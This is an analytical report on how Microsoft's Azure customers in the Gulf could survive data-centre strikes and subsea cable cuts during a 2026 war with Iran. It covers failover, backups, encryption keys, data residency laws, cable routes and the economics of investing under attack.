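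Microsoft can fail over geo-redundant storage itself if it considers a region beyond recovery, but it advises customers not to count on this. It makes sense for the ministry to agree on a rule in peacetime, such as failing over after 60 minutes without service unless Microsoft has given a firm repair time.

Once the ministry has moved, it needs a new backup site. After an emergency failover, Azure storage keeps copies only at the new site until the customer sets up replication to another site. This could matter a lot in a long war, especially if the new site is in Abu Dhabi.

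How quickly the service restarts depends largely on how much of it the customer pays to keep ready. Suppose the permit system costs $50,000 a month to run (all these prices are invented). Keeping only a copy of the data in Europe might add $5,000 a month and leave the ministry rebuilding its system for a day or two. A small set of running machines that engineers can expand might add $15,000 and cut the recovery time to an hour. A full duplicate would add about $50,000 and could take over in minutes. A ministry with 100 systems probably can't afford to duplicate them all, so a resilience assessment should show which five or ten most need it.

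### What a ministry would lose

Suppose the permit database takes 200 new entries a minute, day and night. If the distant copy lags by 15 minutes when the home region fails, the ministry may lose

200 × 15 = 3,000 entries.

If its only distant copy is a nightly backup, and the region fails just before the next one, the loss is

200 × 60 × 24 = 288,000 entries.

| Newest copy outside the region | Entries lost at worst |
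|---|---|
| A database copy 5 seconds behind | About 17 |
| A copy 15 minutes behind | 3,000 |
| An hourly backup | 12,000 |
| A nightly backup | 288,000 |
| None | All of them |

The nightly figure is slightly optimistic because it assumes that a backup reaches Europe the moment it starts. If copying takes three hours and the region is lost just before 3 am, that night's backup is incomplete and the ministry has to use the previous night's. That copy is 27 hours old, so 324,000 entries are missing.

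Azure's database service can usually keep a distant copy within seconds of the original, but a nightly backup is cheaper and good enough for many systems. A ministry can re-enter a lost day of parking permits from emailed receipts. Losing a day of property sales is more serious, because a seller whose sale has vanished from the register could sell the same house again. The ministry might therefore pay to keep a distant copy of the land register within 5 seconds of the original and use nightly backups for parking permits.

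Azure also helps staff work out what is missing by reporting a "last sync time" for geo-redundant storage. Everything written before that time has reached the partner region. If the last sync was at 14:05 and the region failed at 14:20, staff can ask the public to resubmit anything filed in those 15 minutes. Without the sync time, they would have to check entries one by one or wait for complaints.

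A backup also takes time to restore. If the database holds 10 terabytes and the ministry can use a connection of one gigabit per second, moving it takes

80,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. If the backup is in the same European region as the new machines, the connection should be much faster. The slow case is the one where the ministry has kept its backup in its own basement and has to send it abroad in the middle of a war.

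### When good copies are not enough

Even if every entry is safe in Europe, the permit service may not start. Staff and citizens have to log in, the software has to decrypt the data, and users have to reach the new site. The ministry needs to check that none of these steps depends on anything in the lost region.

Logging in depends on an identity service, which checks passwords and controls what each person may do. If the ministry runs its own identity server in Dubai and that site is lost, no one will be able to log in to the European copy. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, runs across many data centres, so losing one region shouldn't stop it. But a country cut off from outside networks might be unable to reach it, even if the ministry's server hall is undamaged.

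Shared global services can also fail without an attack. On 12 November 2026 an outage left users around the world unable to reach Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services. Schools and businesses across the Gulf rushed to find alternatives, and experts said weak backup plans and opportunistic scams could worsen the damage, according to Arab News' *The Microsoft global outage* (2026). A second Azure region would not have let users send email that day. An organisation that plans to coordinate its recovery over Teams should have another channel, and probably a printed list of phone numbers. It should also decide in advance how staff can tell a real instruction from a scammer's.

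Encryption keys are a harder problem. Azure encrypts stored data, and Microsoft normally manages the keys. Governments and banks often prefer to control the keys themselves, to limit what Microsoft can read or hand over. In October 2026 Microsoft released tools that give customers more control over their keys, according to *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026). But a customer that controls its own key can also lose it. If the only key was in the burnt building, the copy of the data in Europe can never be read.

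Azure's Key Vault, which stores such keys, automatically copies them from Dubai to Abu Dhabi, but Qatar has no partner region to copy them to. A Qatari customer can back up its key, but Microsoft's rules allow it to restore the backup only within the same Azure "geography", which in this case covers only Qatar. A ministry that had copied its data abroad and backed up its key could therefore still be unable to restore the key there. One way to avoid this is to create the key on the customer's own equipment and load it into vaults in both Doha and Europe in advance.

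The network is the last thing to check. If the permit system accepts connections only from the ministry's private network, and that network runs through Dubai, nobody will reach the European copy. The country's international links could also be down.

To keep services running in isolation, Microsoft offers a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's own hardware. In February 2026, just before the war, it presented new parts of a "sovereign private cloud" in the Middle East, with computing, office software and AI that can keep working in isolated environments, according to TechAfrica News (2026). This would suit a hospital or a police headquarters. Unlike a copy in Europe, however, the hardware is exposed to attacks on the country, and it often sits in an ordinary building with less fire protection than a data centre.

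### When the safest copy is illegal

Data residency laws often forbid keeping a copy in a stable, distant country, and the rules vary by sector. A 2019 UAE law generally forbids storing or sending health data abroad, although a minister can grant exceptions. The UAE central bank requires banks to keep their main system of record in the country, but they may be able to keep a second copy elsewhere with its approval.

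There are good reasons for residency rules. Data abroad is exposed to foreign courts and police, and a government may not want another state to have any influence over its population register. If the provider is American, US courts can also order it to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored, under the CLOUD Act of 2018. Stanford has warned about US jurisdiction over data that customers keep with the big American clouds, according to *Microsoft promotes AI sovereignty through local data* (Chang, 2026). Keeping data in Doha with an American provider doesn't remove this risk, so residency rules give less protection from US courts than they seem to.

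The simplest solution is an emergency exemption that lets data leave the country under certain conditions. Ukraine changed its law a week before the invasion and got its data out in time. But a Gulf state that waits for the first strike would have to start copying its data while the site is under threat and other customers are competing for the same cables. It would be safer to allow an encrypted copy abroad in peacetime, and to require a formal emergency only before anyone decrypts it or runs a service on it.

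The encryption key can't be held only in the home country. A government could split it into, for example, five shares, any three of which restore the key, and give two to officials in the capital and three to ambassadors in different countries. The ambassadors could then restore the key if the capital were lost, and no single ambassador could read the data. However, the three could also read it without permission from home, which some governments might find hard to accept.

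A government can also make an agreement with the country that hosts the copy. The best-known arrangement is a "data embassy", a data centre abroad that stays under the home country's control and has protections like those of an embassy. Estonia signed such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017. It keeps copies of its most important registers on its own servers in a Luxembourg state data centre, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the space without Estonia's consent.

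Renting Azure machines in Luxembourg does not give a government the same protection as Estonia's data embassy there. Estonia owns its servers, so its treaty with Luxembourg covers most of the parties who could get at the data. If Qatar, for example, rented machines from Microsoft under a similar treaty, an American court could still send Microsoft an order, because the treaty would not bind the United States. If only Qatar held the encryption key, Microsoft could hand over only encrypted data, which may be enough protection for an emergency copy that nobody reads in peacetime.

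Gulf states have mostly thought about hosting data embassies for others. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers keep data in its data centres under their own country's law. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments do much the same in the kingdom. These plans made sense for countries that wanted to attract the cloud industry, but the war, in which Amazon lost a whole cloud region in Bahrain, has made them much less appealing to customers looking for a safe place to keep a spare copy.

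These states now need another country to host their data. In January 2026, before the war, the UAE and India agreed to explore setting up data embassies, but that is still a long way from a signed treaty. India is a plausible host because Mumbai is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Dubai and India is not a party to the war. An agreement among the Gulf states would be quicker to negotiate and easier to accept politically, but it would keep the copies within range of Iran. Jeddah is on the far side of Saudi Arabia from Iran, but it is closer to the Houthis than the Eastern Province is.

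It isn't clear how far Gulf governments relaxed their rules after the strikes on Amazon. A regulator may have quietly allowed particular banks to copy their records to Europe. That would have been sensible in March, but other banks can't plan around a private exemption, and they need to know before the next attack whether a copy in Frankfurt would get them fined. Microsoft could help by asking each of the four governments for a written answer, although its commitments on sovereign data may discourage it from asking if a government takes "sovereign" to mean that no data leaves the country.

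### Why AI is harder to move

A trained AI model is a file, so it is easy to copy. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Sending it abroad at ten gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, so even a very valuable Arabic model could have copies on several continents within hours.

Running an AI service elsewhere is the difficult part, because it needs the same kind of scarce chips that were lost. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 that weigh well over a tonne and draw more than 100 kilowatts each. Moving 10,000 chips out of a threatened site would mean finding a building for about 139 racks, with some 20 megawatts of spare power and enough liquid cooling. The move would probably also need new permission from the United States, which licensed Microsoft's chips for the UAE. Nobody could do this in the weeks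 between a first strike and a second.

The alternative is to keep spare chips in another country, but idle AI chips are very expensive and there may not be many. Before the war, Microsoft described its problem in the UAE as keeping pace with demand, so it is unlikely to have had much spare capacity there. A cheaper approach is to decide which AI services are essential and reserve chips abroad only for those. If a country uses 10,000 chips at peak, but hospitals, emergency calls and fraud checks need only 400 of them, reserving 400 abroad costs about 4% as much as duplicating everything. Office assistants and image generators would be slow or unavailable for a while.

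Distance matters less for AI than for a payment system, because a chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer and the trip to Europe adds only a tenth of a second. That makes it technically easy to send requests abroad, but residency rules can again prevent this. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that its Copilot assistant would support processing data inside the UAE, according to Zawya. A ministry that uses Copilot for this reason may not be allowed to send its questions to Europe if the local chips are lost.

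Training a model, unlike running one, can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Engineers regularly save the unfinished model and resume from the last save after a failure. If a training run on 10,000 chips saves every three hours and sends each save abroad, a strike destroys at most 30,000 chip-hours of work. At a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour, that is $90,000, far less than the chips themselves cost. But training can't continue until the company finds another 10,000 chips that can work closely together, which could take months.

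A customer that is mainly worried about losing its connection to the cloud can keep a smaller model on its own machines. In October 2026 Microsoft made Foundry Local, its software for running AI models offline, available on customers' own hardware, according to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). A hospital could normally use the large cloud model and switch to the small one when the connection fails. The small model would make more mistakes, so the hospital should find out beforehand which tasks are safe to give it.

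## Cables: the second routes in and out of the Gulf

A Gulf ministry that keeps a copy of its data in Europe needs long-distance fibre cables to update the copy, and its users need the same cables to reach it if the home site burns down. Many of these cables run through waters where Iran or its Houthi allies have attacked ships. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million by 2030 on subsea and land connections across the Middle East, which could pay for other routes out of the Gulf.

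### What stops when the links fail

If every cable between Qatar and the outside world failed but Microsoft's buildings in Doha were undamaged, a hospital in Doha could probably still use a system hosted there, because that traffic stays on domestic fibre. Customers abroad would lose access, and so might local staff whose logins depend on a service in another country. Microsoft's engineers outside Qatar couldn't manage the machines. AI chips that serve foreign customers would sit idle, which would be a serious problem for governments that want their countries to become global AI hubs.

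Replication to other regions would also stop. If a strike destroyed the data centre a week after the cables failed, the copy in Europe would be a week old. Cutting the cables first would therefore make a later strike on the data centre much more damaging.

In March, Amazon customers whose storage still worked could copy their data abroad because the cables were intact. As late as 26 May, Cochrane (2026) reported in *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet* that no cable in the Strait of Hormuz had been damaged.

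### Hormuz and the Red Sea

The Gulf is almost enclosed by land, so a subsea cable can leave it only through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. According to the South African Sunday Times (2026), the main cables there include AAE-1, which runs from Southeast Asia to Europe; FALCON, which connects the Gulf to India and Egypt; and the Gulf Bridge system, which links all the Gulf countries, including Iran. Because of long-standing problems with Iran, the operators laid all the cables in the strait on the Omani side, where they lie close together. In *Navigating Hostile Waters*, an analysis for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, Mauldin (2026) considers this clustering an extra risk because one dragged anchor could cut several cables.

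After leaving the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, a cable to Europe usually rounds Arabia and enters the Red Sea through a second strait, Bab al-Mandeb, off Yemen. It then crosses Egypt to the Mediterranean. Capacity's *Iran-US war puts subsea cable network on a knife-edge* (2026) counted 17 cables in the Red Sea. If a bank in Doha has a backup in Frankfurt, any traffic sent between them by sea has to pass through both straits.

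Estimates of how much of the world's data passes through the Red Sea vary widely. Steptoe, a US law firm, put it at 17% of global traffic, and Cochrane put it at about 30%. *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), in The Straits Times, quotes lower figures from Mauldin: about 3% of global international demand and 10% of traffic between regions. He put the share of international bandwidth passing through Hormuz at under 1%. His firm's business is tracking cable capacity, so his figures are probably the most reliable of these. They also suggest that cutting the Hormuz cables would mainly affect the Gulf.

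Within the Gulf, a country's risk depends on where its cables come ashore and which neighbours it can reach by land. Mauldin describes the situation in the four countries in Microsoft's plan as follows.

| Country | Main way out by sea | Links by land |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | From Fujairah, outside the strait | To neighbouring countries |
| Saudi Arabia | From the Red Sea coast | To Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar |
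| Qatar | Through the strait | To Saudi Arabia |
| Kuwait | Through the strait | To Saudi Arabia and Iraq |

Qatar is probably in the weakest position. Saudi Arabia is its only neighbour by land, and closed that border from 2017 to 2021 in a political dispute. Microsoft's Saudi cloud region will be on the Gulf coast, but most of Saudi Arabia's international capacity is on the Red Sea coast, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The cloud region will therefore rely on long domestic lines as well as on the Red Sea cables.

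Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) states that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on the cables under the strait. Mauldin contradicts this for Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, which all have land links, but he warns that those links may not have the capacity to take over all the traffic.

### The Red Sea cuts of September 2025

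Microsoft had some practice at rerouting traffic before the war. In September 2025 four cables failed in the Red Sea, probably because a ship dragged its anchor. On 6 September Microsoft warned on its Azure status page of longer delays for traffic passing through the Middle East to or from Asia or Europe. It moved the traffic to other routes and said by that evening that it was no longer detecting problems on Azure. Internet users in Pakistan, India and the UAE also had slow connections.

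Azure came through well because Microsoft could use other routes with spare capacity. This is only partly reassuring for its Gulf customers, because a data centre in Doha has far fewer routes to anywhere if the Hormuz cables fail than Microsoft's worldwide network has between Singapore and London without the Red Sea.

The repairs took much longer than the rerouting. According to Mauldin, three of the four cables took five months to fix, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026. Earlier, in 2024, a ship damaged by the Houthis dragged its anchor for two weeks and accidentally cut three cables before it sank. Those repairs took six months.

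Such accidents are common. About 200 cable faults occur worldwide each year, mostly from anchors and fishing, and Steptoe cites an industry estimate that only about 1% are deliberate. Cables stay broken longer in the Red Sea than elsewhere because a repair ship needs a permit to enter a country's waters and then has to hold still over the fault, which makes it an easy target.

### Delay and lost capacity

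When a cable fails, traffic can take a longer route. At the speed of light in fibre, a detour of 5,000 kilometres adds

5,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.025 seconds

in each direction, or 50 milliseconds to a round trip. Going around Africa might add 10,000 kilometres and 100 milliseconds. Whether anyone notices depends mostly on how many round trips a task needs one after another.

| Service | Effect of an extra 50 milliseconds per round trip |
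|---|---|
| Email, backups and asynchronous copies | Almost none |
| An AI chatbot that takes several seconds to answer | Hard to notice |
| A video call | Slight, unless the delay was already long |
| A web form that needs ten round trips in a row | Half a second slower |
| A database that waits for a distant copy to confirm every change | Every change takes longer, which may be unacceptable |

Few customers would use the last arrangement between the Gulf and Europe anyway. Most services that already work over that distance can also work with the detour.

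Losing cable capacity can do much more harm than a longer route. The invented bank from earlier handles 200 payments a second and sends 200 megabits of changes a second to an asynchronous copy in Europe. If the cut only lengthens the route, each change arrives 0.025 seconds later, so the bank would lose about five more payments than before in a strike on its home region.

Now suppose that the remaining cables are crowded and the bank gets only 150 megabits a second. Each hour, it can send only 45 minutes' worth of changes. After a day, the European copy is six hours behind, and a strike at that moment would lose

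6 × 3,600 × 200 = 4,320,000 payments.

The bank might not notice the problem, because its customers at home can still pay as usual. It should set an alarm for when the copy falls too far behind, and it could hold back less urgent traffic, such as video archives, to let payments through.

Capacity also limits how quickly customers can all move their data out of a damaged region. Moving 100 petabytes over links carrying one terabit a second would take about nine days. With a tenth of that capacity, it would take about 93 days. MongoDB's customers in Bahrain had a little over three weeks before the region failed, so at the lower capacity most of the data would still have been there.

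Mauldin told Reuters that the effect of cable cuts in the Gulf would depend on how operators rerouted traffic and how much capacity the other routes had. Operators don't generally publish their spare capacity, so it's hard for customers to predict that effect. Satellites can carry urgent messages, but nothing close to the traffic of a modern cable.

### Cables and repair ships during the 2026 war

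In early March, Capacity reported that the war had closed both passages at once for the first time in history. The cables on the seabed kept working, but the closure to ships made repairs and new construction much harder.

Mauldin found that only one repair ship was inside the Gulf in mid-March. e-Marine, which handles repairs there, had its four other ships in the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. If several cables had failed while the strait was closed, the ship in the Gulf would have had to fix them one at a time, assuming it could work safely.

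On 9 May an Iranian military spokesman said the government would "impose fees on internet cables". The Israeli maritime data company Windward then said that Alcatel Submarine Networks, a large French cable installer, had paused all its repairs in the region, and warned that new faults could become permanent. Alcatel had not replied to The National (2026). Windward's warning seems too strong for the Gulf itself, since e-Marine is responsible for repairs there, though a second repair company would be useful in a war.

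The fighting also stopped work on new cables. The Gulf branch of 2Africa, the world's largest subsea cable system, was nearly complete when the war began. In March the laying ship *Ile de Batz* was stuck in a Saudi port, according to heise online's *Submarine cable system 2Africa*, and its operator sent notices of force majeure, which excuse a company from a contract when events beyond its control prevent the work. The Maritime Executive reported that most of the cable was on the seabed, with the last five kilometres to the beach unfinished. The cable can't serve its planned landing points until those ends are connected.

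Another system, SeaMeWe-6, was meant to avoid the Red Sea by entering the Gulf, landing in Bahrain and crossing Saudi Arabia by land. The war made this detour dangerous too.

Iran's threats grew more specific in October. On the 21st, a senior IRGC official said Iran could target seven major cables under the strait if anyone attacked Iranian infrastructure. Two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Tehran had detailed plans, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. Blocking repairs might matter more than the cuts, because Red Sea repairs took months even without a navy trying to stop them.

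Ynet then relayed a Financial Times report that four Iran-linked vessels had lingered over cables in the Gulf of Oman. The tanker *Celestial Sea* circled above 2Africa for just over four hours on 14 October and switched off its tracking system the next day. A fishing boat stayed above two other cables from 21 to 26 October. Windward, which supplied the data, said this fitted "mapping the cable routes, or placing charges or mines on them while dark".

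The vessels' behavior might also be explained by hidden oil deals. Three of them are tankers under US sanctions, and such ships often wait around and turn off their trackers to hide these deals. Windward's best evidence against this explanation is that the vessels sailed normally until they reached the cables. Either way, the ships were on the Fujairah side of the strait, which weakens the UAE's advantage of having its cables land there.

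Iran may prefer threatening the cables to cutting them. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Tehran wants Gulf governments and company executives to pressure Trump, and it would lose some of that leverage once it had cut the cables. Ynet's report of 6 November described threats and suspicious movements but no attack on a cable. But US forces struck an Iranian island later that month, so Iran may consider its conditions for acting met.

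### Routes over land

Gulf companies are planning several routes to Europe that avoid at least one of the straits. *The Gulf's AI boom is driving the race to control the data* (Hancock, 2026) lists the routes' costs and timetables.

| Route | Path | Cost | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC | Oman to Riyadh and Jeddah, by land | Not given | Due around February 2027 |
| Fibre in Gulf (FIG) | Oman to Iraq by sea, then through Turkey | Over $500 million | Late 2027 |
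| SilkLink | Across Syria to the Mediterranean, with links to Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey | $800 million | First phase from late 2027 or early 2028 |
| WorldLink | UAE to Iraq by sea, then through Turkey | $700 million | In phases to about 2031 |

SONIC is the closest to completion and stays within two fairly stable countries. It bypasses Hormuz and Bab al-Mandeb, but it ends on the Red Sea coast, so cable traffic from Jeddah to Europe still has to pass through the northern Red Sea and Egypt. If the Red Sea cables failed, SONIC would help a customer in Riyadh reach India through Oman.

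The chief executive of Ooredoo, the Qatari telecoms company behind FIG, calls it the first Asia–Europe cable to avoid both the Suez Canal and Bab al-Mandeb. But it passes through Hormuz, and cable-laying ships currently can't get into the Gulf. Ooredoo is buying cable and building the land sections in the meantime. It has paused some work in Iraq, where the cable turns towards Europe, so the late 2027 date looks optimistic.

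WorldLink starts inside the Gulf, so its data could reach Europe without passing through Hormuz. Its undersea section would still be close to Iran, and ships would have to lay it there. It would also share its route through Iraq and Turkey with FIG, so a conflict in northern Iraq could cut both. SilkLink avoids all of these waters on its way to the Mediterranean. Its main risk is Syria, where a long civil war has wrecked much of the infrastructure and the government's control may not last.

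Land cables are easy to damage. Builders dig them up by accident, and the equipment that boosts the signal along the way needs power and can be sabotaged. But if the area is safe, a crew can drive to the break and often repair it within hours or days. For a bank whose European copy of its data is falling behind, fast repair could be the biggest advantage of land cables over those in the Red Sea.

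### What Microsoft's $400 million could buy

Geo News reported that Microsoft's pledge covers the whole Middle East, not just the four countries in its main plan. ServerNews described the money as additional to the $10 billion, and Warner wrote that the new subsea and overland cables are for backup connectivity. News accounts of the pledge don't include a route, partner, landing point or opening date.

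Microsoft has been more open about its cable plans outside the Gulf. In July 2026 it joined a consortium to build I-2SEA, a cable from India to Malaysia and Singapore. AsiaOne's *Microsoft partners with Singapore's Lightstorm to build India-Southeast Asia undersea cable* (2026) named all the partners, including Tata Communications and Singapore Telecommunications. War is a reasonable excuse for saying less about the Gulf, although secrecy can achieve only a limited amount because nautical charts show subsea cables so that ships can avoid them. Microsoft may simply not have signed its Gulf contracts yet.

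The sum is too small to pay for FIG, SilkLink or WorldLink alone, but Microsoft doesn't need a whole cable. In 2015 it was already investing in other companies' cables and leasing "dark" fibre, which is installed but not yet used. A cable contains many pairs of fibres, which its owners can divide. If a $500 million cable had 24 pairs, each would cost about $21 million on average. At that price Microsoft could buy a pair on several routes and have money left for the land links at both ends.

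Spreading the money across several routes would do more for resilience than buying a large share of one cable, as long as the routes don't meet in the same strait or cross the same province of Iraq. Microsoft would also have to keep some of the capacity unused. Ooredoo's chief executive says data flows between Asia and Europe grow by about 30% a year. At that rate, a backup link that could carry all the traffic in 2027 could carry only about half of it by 2030, unless Microsoft kept adding capacity.

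Customers would benefit from knowing which cables carry copies of their data today, how much traffic the remaining routes could take if those cables failed, and whose data would be sent first. A ministry in Doha can ask Microsoft for these details privately. It has good reason to ask soon, because even SONIC isn't due until about February 2027, and Qatar's traffic would still have to cross Saudi Arabia to reach it.

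## Why Microsoft kept its plans and added to them, and the case against

Microsoft's fullest explanation of why it invests in the Gulf dates from November 2025, almost four months before the war, and covers only the UAE. The company has said much less about why the investment still makes sense given the risk of attack, so outsiders have to infer most of its reasoning. Microsoft declined to comment when CNBC asked hyperscalers about their Gulf plans nearly three months into the war, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*. In September Smith said the Middle East had an "opportunity to lead" in AI, as Combs reported, but that doesn't explain why Microsoft finds the risk acceptable.

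### The reasons Microsoft has given

Before the war, Microsoft's main argument for building in the UAE was the country's high demand for AI. Demand alone is a rather weak reason to build locally, because a chatbot used in the UAE can run in Europe.

Data residency rules require some customers to store their data in the country. Analysts at DC Byte, which tracks the data-centre market, attributed Gulf investment partly to demand for fast connections and local data storage, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East data centres face uncertainties amid rising tensions*. The demand argument is therefore strongest for banks, ministries and hospitals bound by residency rules, but these customers would also lose the most if every local copy of their data were destroyed.

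Microsoft cited an IDC forecast that the company, its partners and its cloud customers would generate $44 billion in new revenue for the Saudi economy from 2027 to 2030. IDC attributed $5.9 billion of that, or about 13.4%, to the new cloud region. Microsoft sponsored the study, and most of the revenue would go to other companies, so the forecast is more useful for persuading a government than for judging whether the cloud region will pay for itself.

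Microsoft's other stated reason is its long-term relationship with governments. In 2025 it described a "long-term approach" to the UAE and argued that exports of advanced chips depend on trust between nations. Gulf governments have continued to publicly support the company during the war. In August a Saudi deputy minister welcomed its upcoming cloud region. On 15 November Kuwait's prime minister attended the opening of a Microsoft innovation centre, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait PM attends opening of Microsoft's digital innovation center* (2026). Three days later Kuwait was again repelling air attacks. The centre doesn't give Kuwait a cloud region, but the prime minister's attendance suggests that Kuwait expects Microsoft to stay.

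Protecting its relationships with Gulf governments is one of Microsoft's more convincing reasons for staying. These governments are large customers, write the data residency rules, and own many of the companies Microsoft sells to. If Microsoft left during the war, it might struggle to win their contracts for years afterwards. Tara Davies of the investment firm KKR gave a similar reason for her firm's confidence in the region: "this is a game that lasts decades." But Microsoft could probably have protected these relationships by keeping its existing promises, so they explain its decision to stay better than its decision to invest more.

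### What outsiders infer

Joseph Jarnecki, a research fellow at the think tank RUSI, expects Gulf states to continue their AI drive because the incentives behind it remain in place for now, according to RUSI's *Iran and the Middle East*. Cheap electricity is one of those incentives. The Next Web put industrial power in Gulf markets at around $0.11 per kilowatt-hour before the war, against $0.25 to $0.40 in parts of Europe. A 200-megawatt site running constantly would save, even against the lowest of those European prices,

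200,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.14 ≈ $245 million a year.

The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE is a $30 billion project, which implies about $6 billion for 200 megawatts. The annual saving on power is therefore roughly 4% of the site's cost. However, power is also cheap in the United States, where a site would not face Iranian drone attacks. The war has raised energy prices, which may have narrowed the Gulf's advantage.

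Another likely reason is that Microsoft had already built much of what it needed. Its Saudi buildings were finished, and it can't recover what it spent on concrete and cooling pipes by leaving the buildings empty. Its decision should therefore depend only on what the site will earn from now on compared with what it could save by leaving. That makes it sensible to open the Saudi region even at a level of danger that would have stopped Microsoft from starting it, but it doesn't justify building anything new.

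Microsoft's hard-won licences to ship Nvidia chips to the UAE would also be worth less if the company left. But they are already less of an advantage now that the US government has approved large sales to G42 and Humain. Microsoft could also install its next chips in Texas without an export licence, and it could surely find customers for them there because AI computing is scarce. The licences matter only if chips earn more in the UAE than in the US, or if using the licences keeps Microsoft in favour with the US and UAE governments.

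The G42 partnership makes leaving harder because Microsoft has invested in the company and depends on its subsidiary Khazna for the next 200 megawatts of capacity. The partnership may also help Microsoft when the government decides which buildings get air defence, since G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. But it makes the plan harder for outsiders to judge, because the executive who announced the plan is also a director of a company that benefits from it.

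Amazon's losses may have given Microsoft a chance to win customers. A bank that has to keep its data in the UAE and lost its Amazon systems in March might well have moved to Azure in Dubai. But Amazon said most affected customers resumed work in its other regions, so many of them are still Amazon customers. Amazon is also rebuilding in the UAE and plans to open its Saudi region this month, which would leave Microsoft little time to win them over. Microsoft does not appear to have published any figure for customers it gained from Amazon. Some companies may also have decided after the strikes to avoid every Gulf data centre, including Microsoft's.

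Finally, Microsoft can easily afford the plan. Its capital expenditure, including leases, was $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $150 billion a year at that pace. TradeArabia reported that the Gulf total also includes running costs. Probably only about $7 billion of it is capital expenditure. Spread through the end of 2030, that is about $1.6 billion a year, or 1.1% of the $150 billion. The true share is probably smaller, since the industry has kept raising its spending. Amazon alone committed $220 billion for 2026, according to Haranas.

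Microsoft can afford a loss on this investment, so it can take the risk for fairly modest reasons, such as staying on good terms with four governments. That doesn't make the investment a good one. Warner called the plan "a vote of confidence" in the region, and it is, though a fairly inexpensive one for a company of this size.

### How much danger a site can bear

A simple calculation shows how much risk would cancel the profit from a data centre. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose a site costs $1 billion and earns 14% a year after wear and tear, while Microsoft's cost of capital (the return its investors could get elsewhere at similar ordinary risk) is 10%. The site earns 4% more than it needs to, a surplus of

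$1 billion × 0.04 = $40 million a year.

If there is a 4% chance each year that an attack destroys the whole site, the expected loss is also $40 million, so the surplus disappears. Above 4%, Microsoft would do better to build elsewhere.

The answer changes if the site already exists. Suppose Microsoft could recover half of its value, mainly by shipping the chips out. Leaving would free $500 million, which could earn $50 million a year elsewhere. Staying earns $140 million, so it is $90 million better, and it puts only the recoverable $500 million at risk. The break-even chance is

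$90 million ÷ $500 million = 18% a year.

The timing of the danger matters too. Say that a new site faces one dangerous period just after it opens and is then safe for 15 years. The surplus over those years is worth about $300 million today. If q is the chance of losing the site in the dangerous period, Microsoft breaks even when

(1 − q) × $300 million = q × $1 billion,

which gives a q of about 23%.

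| Invented case | Chance of total loss that cancels the surplus |
|---|---|
| New site, equal danger every year | 4% a year |
| Finished site, half its value recoverable | 18% a year |
| New site, danger only just after opening | 23% in total |

The war so far allows a crude comparison. In under seven months, Amazon permanently lost data in one of its three UAE zones and in all three zones of its Bahrain region. Microsoft has seven Gulf sites, four in the UAE (counting Abu Dhabi as one) and three in Qatar, and no confirmed losses. Across both companies, four of 13 sites, or about 31%, lost data. In the UAE alone, one of seven did, or about 14%.

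These samples are tiny, and the losses in Bahrain were closely connected. Still, if every year were like 2026, a new UAE site with this surplus would be a bad investment. To justify building, Microsoft would need to expect the danger to fall or its profits to be much higher than in the example. Both are possible. When Microsoft announced its plan, the UAE had been largely spared since May, and a company that can't keep up with demand may be able to charge high prices.

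The calculation leaves out several important costs and benefits:

- **Staff.** Microsoft had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE in 2025. Most of them presumably don't work inside data centres, but the IRGC has threatened offices too, and a higher return doesn't compensate for a death.
- **Customers' data.** Microsoft's standard contract excludes failures caused by war, so customers bear most of their own losses. If losing the site also cost them $2 billion, the total loss would be $3 billion, and the break-even chance for everyone together would fall from 4% to about 1.3%.
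- **Air defence.** A government that shoots down drones makes the site safer at public expense, which helps Microsoft's return.
- **The cost of withdrawing.** Microsoft would have to move customers, break or renegotiate contracts, and explain itself to governments whose business it wants later. These costs make it worth staying at a higher level of danger.

The most troubling omission is probably the customers' losses. A plan can be profitable for Microsoft and still serve a country poorly if the only copy of its land register is in a Microsoft data center.

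### Insurance

Ordinary commercial property policies exclude war damage, so an owner that wants cover for a drone strike has to buy it separately. In March, Emily Harding of the Washington think tank CSIS recommended in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that the US government check whether technology companies faced a gap in insurance payouts for acts of war, and consider acting as a backup insurer.

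Insurers have very little experience to base a price on. According to *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026), the March strikes were the first known deliberate attacks on commercial data centres in wartime. The article covers research by the insurance broker Howden, which found that war risks and other hazards cluster in ways that individual insurance programmes don't capture. For example, an insurer might think it has spread its risk by covering five companies, when all five have data centres within range of the same drones. One campaign could leave it owing money on every policy, so it has to charge more or limit how much it insures in one area.

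In the $1 billion example, war insurance at 2% of the site's value would cost $20 million a year, or half the surplus. At 5%, it would cost more than the surplus. The price may also rise when an owner most wants cover. Sellers (2026) reported in *Multiple fatalities reported as drones, missiles hit Saudi international airports* that insurers were on alert after the October strikes, which came two weeks after Microsoft's announcement.

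Microsoft can go without insurance more easily than most companies. Its profit was around $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could pay for the loss of a $1 billion site with about four days' earnings. The same loss could ruin a smaller developer that borrows to build a single campus, and its lenders will usually insist on insurance. Microsoft's partners may also carry part of the risk. If Khazna owns the buildings and Microsoft owns the chips, each would need its own insurance, but the companies haven't published how they would share a loss.

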